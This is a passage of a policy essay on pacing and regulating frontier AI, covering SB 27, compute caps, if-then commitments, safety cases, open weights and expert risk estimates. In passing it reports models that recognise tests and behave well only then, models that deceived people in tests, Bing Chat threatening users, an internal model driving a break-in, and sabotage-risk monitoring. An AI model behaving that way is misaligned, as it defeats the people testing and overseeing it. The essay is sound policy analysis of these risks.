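Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain by self-interest. Anthropic would probably benefit from a single weak federal law that overrode state laws and protected compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The waiting period would also bind Anthropic, while smaller competitors could use its newest model for research immediately if the law exempted them.

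The race may explain why a company would ask for a law that restricts it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the press conference for SB 27, said that companies largely neglect basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind. A company could sincerely want a rule for everyone and still be unwilling to slow down much alone. Anthropic's trial fits this description because it lasts 14 days, far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require.

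### What pacing would mean in practice

Leicht's main complaint is that no one knows what pacing means, so supporters can promise benefits it would not bring and opponents can attack plans nobody has proposed. SB 27, which came less than three weeks after Leicht's essay, resolves part of this problem by defining a cap and a lag, but the proposals still differ enormously in strength.

| Proposal | What it restricts | By how much |
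|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Research with a new model | 14 days |
| Amodei's legislation | Research with a new model | 60 to 90 days at first |
| AI Futures Project, lag | Research with a new model | Perhaps 9 months |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Computing for anything except customers and safety | At most 5% |
| SB 27 | Research with a new model, and computing for research | Not yet decided |
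| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Prohibited |

Leicht distinguishes input limits, which reduce the resources for research; safety gates, which make further development conditional on meeting a standard; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress in a given time. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but they seem fairly easy to game. SB 27, for example, counts computing operations but lets each developer choose how to count them, so a company with many kinds of chips could assign its chips in whatever way made its research share look smallest. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon supports other parts of the bill but has a related concern that the cap relies on fractions of computing.

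The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a different rule, under which a company would have to release a model publicly before using it for its own AI research. This would let outsiders see what models the laboratories have and prevent any company from secretly pulling ahead. However, it might not slow research. It would also give companies a reason to release models before they were safe, so that they could start using them for research sooner. Mowshowitz, in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), fears that the incentives would be too perverse.

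Leicht nevertheless expects governments to try pacing soon, whether or not a careful method is ready. Without one, politicians frightened by the speed of progress may shut down one or two laboratories, ban new models or order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Leicht considers the last of these a crude mistake, while the AI Futures Project lists it as a way to enforce a pause.

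## Wait for evidence and tie rules to it

Slowing research has a fairly certain downside, while its benefit depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. People who distrust these forecasts would rather governments restrict AI only after someone shows that a specific danger is real. Waiting could let governments target that danger and avoid the risk of burdening a whole industry to prevent something that was never going to happen.

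This view helped defeat SB 1047. Casper and colleagues quote Newsom's veto message, in which he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

### A high standard for costly rules

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. A ban or a licensing system would presumably count as highly committal, unlike a request for data.

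The article sets four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the *marginal risk* of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older technology. If a search engine finds the same dangerous instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot removes very little danger, so research on marginal risk can reveal a misdirected rule before it becomes law. Under the blueprint, lawmakers would agree now on which policy suits each situation, but wait to choose a policy and its target until they know which situation they are in.

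Casper and colleagues find these milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", because it's unclear what would count as reaching them. For example, the first milestone was arguably complete before the article appeared, because researchers had already published a large database of AI risks.

Waiting for evidence, like insurance, works much better for frequent, survivable harms than for an engineered pandemic, because the first conclusive evidence of that danger might be the pandemic itself. Getting evidence earlier requires a warning sign, usually something the model can do.

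### If a model can do this, then add that safeguard

Holden Karnofsky proposed such a system for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). An *if-then commitment* specifies a capability and the safeguards that a developer must have in place once a model has it. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer might have to block such requests and protect the model's weights against theft. In a later Carnegie paper, Karnofsky adds that developers would delay deployment if necessary.

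People who disagree about the future can still agree on a commitment to apply safeguards once a model has a particular capability. The safeguards burden nobody until then, so someone who expects that to take 20 years gives up almost nothing by signing, and someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard in time. The commitment postpones the decision about which models to restrict and when, but its drafters still need a risk model to choose the capability. A commitment based on abilities useful for building weapons, for example, would not protect anyone from unemployment. Somebody must also test for the capability, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

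Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary example of this approach, and it has had problems at nearly every step. Even experts with good access can't always tell whether a model meets the condition that triggers a rule. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

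The company can also rewrite the condition. In August, it reported updating its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but the company chose the thresholds it had to meet.

Safeguards can have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but did not run them on conversations with its contractors until April 2026.

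Finally, a company can withdraw the promise to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that writes its thresholds years ahead will get some wrong. But outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company may drop when keeping it becomes expensive.

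A law would remove most of this discretion, but people would still be tempted to reinterpret a condition once a model met it. Someone drafting a commitment in 2020 might well have chosen deceptive behaviour by a model as a reason to pause all development. Models have since deceived people in tests, and development has continued.

### Why the evidence may never arrive

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that acts only on that evidence will systematically neglect some dangers.

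Much of the bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause that other developers could have learned from. Companies also have legal reasons not to investigate thoroughly, and lawyers commonly advise engineers not to describe a product's dangers in writing because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A high standard of evidence therefore favours the developers that investigate least.

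Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or lower intelligence, which is much harder to detect. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. A 2024 review found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

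A clean record is weak evidence of safety if the feared event is rare. *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. If one flight in ten were fatal, a shuttle would still have about a 39% chance of surviving its first nine flights (0.9⁹).

Casper and colleagues also accuse industries of using demands for evidence to avoid regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel companies later used similar arguments. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. That group's later work lists such ties.

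A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, and asking for evidence is sometimes right. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but little misuse followed when the full model came out. A law restricting every model as capable as GPT-2 would have burdened nearly all later work on language models for almost no benefit.

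### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides are closer on policy than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food additive is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because a government would learn more through them.

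Casper and colleagues list 15 such policies, and supporters of evidence-based policy accept many of them. Both sides want developers to test models before release, tell the public more about their safety practices, let independent researchers examine their models, report serious incidents and monitor what happens after release. Casper and colleagues also want governments to make many of these steps compulsory, and courts to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. In February 2025 they counted only one of the 15 as fully in place in the United States, a government institute for AI safety. Several states have since passed the disclosure and incident-reporting laws described earlier.

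Developers might object that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence should affect policy.

Rules of this kind let lawmakers postpone choosing which activity to restrict, but lawmakers still have to decide what must be reported. The Hugging Face break-in apparently fell outside the state laws' definitions of a reportable incident. A reporting rule can therefore miss an unfamiliar danger just as a restriction can. The mistake does less harm in a reporting rule, because a bad definition creates needless paperwork or loses information rather than blocking useful research, but the lost information may be the evidence lawmakers were waiting for.

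### Making the company show that its model is safe

Under an if-then rule, a company may usually go ahead when nobody knows what its model can do, because nobody has shown that the model meets the rule's condition. Requiring a *safety case* puts the burden of proof on the company. A safety case is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a given system is safe enough to use, and a company that can't make this argument may not use the system.

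Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes how a rule could use safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Before deploying a model, a company would have to persuade outside auditors that the model will do no harm and that people can keep it under control. If the auditors were unconvinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. For example, a model might pass every safety test, but the auditors might suspect that it can recognise tests and behaves well only during them. The company would then have to stop unless it could show otherwise, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

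This is the strongest of the conditional rules, and it leaves the most undecided. Lawmakers don't have to name a capability, because the company must work out how its model could cause harm and address each possibility. But the rule can block safe models along with dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. All 80 safe models pass the tests, and so do 10 of the dangerous ones, because they detect that they are being tested. About 11% of the models that pass are then dangerous. If the auditors will accept no more than 1%, and have no better way to tell the models apart, they must stop all 90. To let the 80 safe models through, they would need tests that catch all 20 dangerous ones.

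### Westover's objections

Westover, who writes for Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants stricter limits than safety cases would provide. Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Blocking every deployment it flagged would still leave other dangers. For example, thieves could steal a company's research methods and build a harmful model, even if the company never built one. Westover cites an October incident in which a security startup got into some of Anthropic's internal systems, though Anthropic said the intrusion exposed no model weights.

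Defenders can answer that a safety case need not be limited to a model's release. Anthropic's published risk assessments already cover what its models might do inside the company and how it protects their weights, and the proposal Lifland discusses would require an assessment whenever a company began training a new frontier model. This answers most of the objection, but stolen ideas are harder to cover because a safety case is about a particular system, while a training method can be used to build many. A separate security duty would probably deal with them better.

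Westover also thinks the rule could stop a company too late, and compares following it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A sudden halt would leave governments little time to negotiate an international agreement, and other countries may not believe a company that promises to stop only when things become dangerous.

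A regulator could leave a larger safety margin by requiring a safety case for the next model before training starts. The company would then have to predict what that model will be able to do. This would work well if such predictions were reliable, but doubts about them are a large part of the reason to wait for evidence.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Taken literally, the rule requires a company without a convincing argument to stop, but Westover worries that in practice it wouldn't. With no agreed way to judge the arguments, auditors would rely on unprincipled judgment while companies and governments pressed them to approve. Developers would then carry on as before with an official "stamp of approval".

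Westover prefers limits that leave less to judgment, such as a six-month deployment lag, or a cap on computing for AI research at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Officials could check these more easily, though a legislature that gave in to pressure over safety cases might also shorten the lag. The limits would also apply equally to a company with an excellent safety argument and a company with none. Westover still wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment, and would later let such assessments inform the pace of progress. Westover and defenders of safety cases therefore disagree largely about what to do before that science exists.

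### What METR's review could confirm

Anthropic has come close to writing safety cases for its own models, which shows how much current evidence can support. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, including Karnofsky, 2025), a first trial run in October 2025, concluded that the risk of the company's models sabotaging people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low.

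Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the new rating, argues that the models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, and that the faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to cause great harm. It also argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults that nobody has found, and that if one does, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a disaster.

To illustrate such an argument with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a severe hidden fault, a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it, and a 2% chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe if they failed. Multiplying the three gives a 0.04% risk of catastrophe. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 1%, even though the company's training and safeguards are as good as before.

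METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's real argument also depended on capability. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

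The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A deeper investigation might have found stronger support for the safeguards or more serious problems with them.

The review supports both sides of the dispute over safety cases. Auditors were willing to criticise a company that could have blocked their work, which counts against Westover's fear that they would approve everything. But they were judging models they thought too weak to cause a catastrophe, and a verdict based on that weakness will stop being valid as models improve. METR (2026) had already found in June that 38 of its hardest software tasks could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, though other evidence led it to think the model probably could not automate research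 projects lasting several weeks. An honest auditor with the same evidence about the alignment of a much more capable model would probably have to refuse approval.

Better evidence might change that, but companies have reasons to keep it private. In November, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the missing material. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to the committee that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

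Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for auditors to verify, so outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Casper and colleagues suggest giving governments the full documents and the public a redacted version. This approach would have answered the committee's request without helping Anthropic's competitors. It would do less for Cotra's purpose, because companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, and outside scientists can't check a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

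## Does the best rule depend on which risk is real?

Lawmakers who act before the evidence arrives have to choose a rule without knowing which dangers are real. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of the most disputed measures protect against one danger but make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations that a government can monitor helps if the threat is a superintelligent system that nobody can control. But if the threat is people and companies using AI for their own ends, that policy concentrates power, and wide access is the better defence. They doubt that a compromise would work.

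### The dispute over open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run, change and keep the model. *Open weights* therefore spread both the benefits and the dangers of a model, and nobody can take the weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with a model that runs only on its developer's computers, which the developer can patch or withdraw if it proves hazardous. OpenAI cannot patch or withdraw downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can also train a downloaded model further to remove its safety features.

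In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, 77 organisations defended open weights in a letter on July 24, and some observers accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that the letter had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories argued that downloadable models widen access and give users more control.

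Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open models can increase access and competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but he rejected the claim that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In the post on Anthropic's website, he gave the example of a capable model that might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years. He wanted developers to test any sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed, and called for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

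The balance may be different in cybersecurity, where defenders routinely use freely available tools to find security holes. Even if misuse is the only danger that matters, a limit on open weights could therefore make sense for a model that is dangerous in biology but not for one that is useful mainly for finding bugs.

No general ban had followed by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps, such as restrictions on government purchases and technical defences against distillation.

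### Whom a limit on weights delays

Restricting a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this mathematically for three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal the weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers have almost no such alternatives, and defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, often have few.

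If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). That is also the chance that publishing the weights then would give it something new. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so publication would help a larger share of defenders. But it would also give opportunistic attackers nearly the full capability, because they had no other way to get it.

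Commey compares four policies and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The developer could keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards that skilled users can remove, or publish with few restrictions. Keeping the model closed was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38% of those with the most. Removable safeguards could be worthwhile because they stop casual attackers. A head start helps only if defenders deploy protection in time. If that takes them two years on average and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only about 11% of the time.

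These results depend heavily on assumed numbers. When Commey widened the ranges, the share of all cases in which the closed policy was best rose from 8% to 32%. A regulator can use the model to work out what information they would need, but not to choose a policy.

The record so far weakly favours openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of models already released, but little evidence about much stronger ones. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would end up about 63% higher.

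The largest open models are also hard to run. Commey notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its model Kimi K3. For now, those able to misuse such a model are mostly organisations with money and skill, which may have other ways to get the capability. This protection can disappear quickly, because a developer can distil a large model into small ones that run on ordinary hardware. DeepSeek published six such models alongside R1 in January 2025.

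### The same limit against the other dangers

A limit on releasing weights has one advantage against loss of control, which is that the developer can still shut down a model that behaves dangerously after it is deployed. But the limit does nothing about a model that causes harm inside the laboratory. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Commey cites, identified an internal research model called IM1 as the main driver, and a rule on releases would not have applied to that model.

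If the danger is concentration of power, limiting access to models can do harm. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how quickly access controls can become selective. On June 12, 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. Two weeks later, the government allowed it to release Mythos 5, but only to a select group of large American companies and American agencies. By July 1, Fable 5 was available worldwide, and Anthropic was working with the government to give more organisations access to Mythos.

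Neither model had open weights, so this did not test the limit itself, and the tightest restrictions lasted only weeks. But it shows that officials who control a model's release may also decide who benefits from it. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan fear that this power would grow, because as capable models became cheaper to build, a government trying to keep them scarce would need to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps control what research people could share. They warn that if a technical breakthrough then defeated the controls, a society that relied on them would be badly prepared.

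### Three other measures

A cap on computing for research is meant mainly to prevent loss of control. It does less to prevent misuse, because it delays new models but leaves existing ones available. The slower pace could also give thieves more time to steal models.

A cap on the share of computing that companies may use for research would have a mixed effect on concentration of power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts attributed this danger partly to economies of scale in computing and partly to access to a good model helping a company get further ahead. The cap would slow the second process but would not change the economies of scale. If one company has ten times as much computing as another and both may use 40% of it for research, the larger company still has ten times as much research computing.

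Tests before release are useful against misuse, especially for open-weight models, because they are the developer's last chance to hold back a dangerous model. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on models, accept that such tests could give defenders more time to prepare. But these tests come too late for a model like IM1. They also have little effect on who holds power, unless a government uses its approval to decide which customers get the model.

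Security duties have the widest reach of the four. Protecting a model's weights well makes them harder for criminals or foreign spies to steal. Running the model on isolated computers also makes it harder for the model to reach outside systems or copy itself elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues reason that protections applied to the model itself, including the security of its weights, can reduce many risks at once. But security is a poor defence against abuse of power by a model's owner, because the same measures that can stop a disloyal employee or another state from seizing the model also protect the owner's exclusive control.

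| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on releasing weights | Help against amateurs, but may delay defenders more than states | Let the developer withdraw a model, but do not cover internal use | Do harm by reserving access for a few |
| R&D compute cap | Delays new abilities and leaves existing models available | Helps if researchers use the time well | Slows the leaders but preserves their advantage in computing |
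| Tests before release | Help, especially with open weights | Come too late for harm inside the laboratory | Have little effect, or do harm if officials choose who gets access |
| Security duties | Help against theft | Help to contain a model | Help against seizure, but not against the owner |

### An illustration with two rules

Suppose a government can limit either research or the release of model weights, but not both, and exactly one of two dangers is real. The invented numbers below show the harm that would remain under each rule, where 100 is the harm with no rule.

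| Rule | Harm if loss of control is the real risk | Harm if misuse is the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research limit | 20 | 70 |
| Weight-release limit | 90 | 30 |

Let p be the probability that loss of control is the real risk. The expected harm is then:

Research limit: 20p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 50p

Weight-release limit: 90p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 60p

The research limit is better if 110p is greater than 40, meaning p is above about 36%. If p is 50%, the research limit leaves an expected harm of 45, compared with 60 for the weight-release limit. If the government could find out which danger was real before choosing, the harm would be 20 half the time and 30 the other half, or 25 on average. Perfect knowledge would therefore reduce expected harm by 20 points. If waiting for it would add more than 20 points of harm, the government should act at once.

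Imperfect knowledge may have no value for this choice, because it may not change which rule is better. If a study moved the government's estimate from 50% to 40%, the research limit would still be the better rule. Two advisers who put p at 30% and 40% nearly agree about AI, but they should recommend different rules because the threshold lies between their estimates. An adviser who puts p at 95% should recommend the same rule as the one at 40%, even though they disagree far more about AI.

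Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on calculations of this kind. For AI catastrophes, there is no record of past events like the ones insurers use and no precise model like the rules of poker, so the probabilities are personal judgments. The effects of each policy are just as uncertain, and sometimes it is unclear whether a policy would help or hurt. They prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

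*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper problem, close to Howell's point about uncertainty. Nobody can give a probability to an event they have not imagined, so a table like the one above may lack the column that matters most. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance specialists separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Scenarios like these would add columns to the table, though the numbers in them would still be judgments.

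These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but a government that refuses to estimate p still has to choose a rule. If it accepts the harm figures in the table and adopts the weight-release limit, it is acting as if p were below 36%. Writing the numbers down at least lets critics see which one they dispute.

### How far experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) examines a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also cites a forecasting tournament in which the estimates of specialists differed from those of forecasters with strong records by a factor of about ten.

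Experts also disagree about which danger is worst. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

| Risk | Average estimate | 95% confidence interval | Share of experts naming it among their top three concerns |
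|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 23.5% |

The intervals overlap too much for the panel to rank the three. The dangerous capabilities category includes both misuse and AI systems that act against people's wishes, so it doesn't match a single risk model. The estimates may be too high, because experts rated only the risks in their own fields and people tend to study what worries them. Even so, no risk was a top concern for more than about 27% of the panel, which is a strong reason not to design a rule around any single risk.

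AI systems give much more similar answers than people do. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question, and the middle 90% of them gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The most likely cause was loss of control in 88% of their answers and misuse in almost none. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written and choices developers made in training. Legislative staff who consult a chatbot could easily mistake this agreement for a consensus among experts.

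When an AI system does a task that some people thought AI couldn't do, that disagreement ends without harm. But the disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI might end only if they lost it.

### Why slowing down can add risk

Someone certain that loss of control is the real danger would still need to know how well safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why with an economic model of a company that divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research.

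Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, and it builds up with every month the model is in use. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how long that takes. If safety research achieves nothing, the total hazard on the way from one level of capability to another is:

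Total hazard = sum over all levels of (state hazard per month × months spent at that level) + sum of the step hazards

Slower progress means more months at each level, so the hazard from operating models grows. The hazard from moving between levels stays the same because the company still takes every step. Suppose that operating the current model adds 0.5 points of hazard a month and moving to its successor adds 3. The total is 6 points if the move takes six months and 9 if it takes a year.

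Slowing down reduces the risk only if researchers use the time to make later models safer. If safety research produces no knowledge in Gan's main scenario, requiring minimum shares of computing for customers and safety, like those the AI Futures Project suggested, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on the models researchers may use raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

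A pause early on can be an exception. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company's computing supply keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result depends on Gan's assumption that taking a step quickly makes it no more dangerous, whereas people who worry about an overhang believe that it does make the step more dangerous.

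### Promising both safety and speed

Supporters of pacing often want both a ceiling on the risk in any month and a deadline that prevents a rival from overtaking. Gan calculates when a regulator could guarantee both.

In the scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no stage may arrive more than 12 months late, which gives the company 30 months in all. The calculation then has three steps:

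1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers must therefore halve it about 5.8 times.
2. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and the company devotes all its computing to it, each halving takes 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Less productive research takes proportionally longer. It fits into 30 months only if its productivity is at least 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, of the assumed value.

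Below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises. Above 0.57, success is possible but not certain, since a company that spends all its computing on safety develops nothing. Gan therefore describes a policy that would work if productivity were at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Under this policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing has grown fourfold by then, it can do this with an eighth of its computing and use the rest for more safety research.

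At a productivity of 0.69, this policy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%. But customers would receive no service for 30 months, and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

These figures rest on judgment rather than measurement. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which is much more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher. Gan derived the assumed productivity from the group's guess that a system of safety cases could reduce the risk to about 40%, treating that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The minimum productivity is the same for a starting risk of 5%, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models remains useful for later ones. If half of it didn't, the policy would need research to be more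 productive than Gan assumes.

The general result is more reliable than the numbers. If safety research might be almost useless, a regulator can't honestly promise both a low ceiling and a short delay. Amodei's case for one or two extra years assumes that researchers can now learn a lot from current models. He may well be right, but nobody has measured how much a month of their work reduces the danger.

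### Fixing the danger or fixing the delay

Gan compares the choice of rule with a classic economics problem that Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. The government doesn't know how cheaply firms can clean up their pollution, so a tax on each tonne leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a quota leaves the cost of cleaning up uncertain. Weitzman concluded that the government should use a quota if damage rises steeply once pollution exceeds the target, and a tax if the cost of cleaning up rises more steeply.

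A ceiling on risk is like the quota because it fixes the level of danger and leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Gan sets the ceiling so that it causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A compute cap or a lag causes the same delay however productive safety research is, but leaves the level of danger uncertain.

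Weitzman's reasoning suggests that regulators should fix whichever outcome would do more harm if it went past its target. Someone who mainly fears loss of control should prefer the ceiling, since 25 months of delay would be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI should prefer a fixed delay, because the lead might survive a one-year delay but not a two-year one. People with different risk models should choose different instruments even if they agree that AI progress must slow. The ceiling also has a practical disadvantage, because regulators would have to measure the hazard directly, whereas they could check a cap by counting chips.

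### Measures that help under most risk models

Lawmakers could avoid much of this disagreement by starting with measures that help in nearly every case. Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" policies, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency from developers, early-warning systems and funding for research on risks. They hope people with very different views of AI can agree on these. They put support for open models in a separate group, because open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue this policy cautiously and be ready to change course.

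Kapoor and Narayanan add that both camps support audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Security also belongs on the list. Unlike limits on weights, it is useful against all three dangers in the table of measures.

This is good advice about where to begin, but agreeing on these measures does not settle the disputed choices. If a security duty reduced every harm in the two-rule illustration by 10 points, the research limit would still be better above 36% and worse below it. The measures may also leave most of the danger in place. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 11% for centralisation of power. The survey didn't specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined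 a different set.

The measures can also conflict. Disclosure can help a company's competitors, as Anthropic feared when it redacted METR's study, and strict security can keep out independent researchers as well as thieves.

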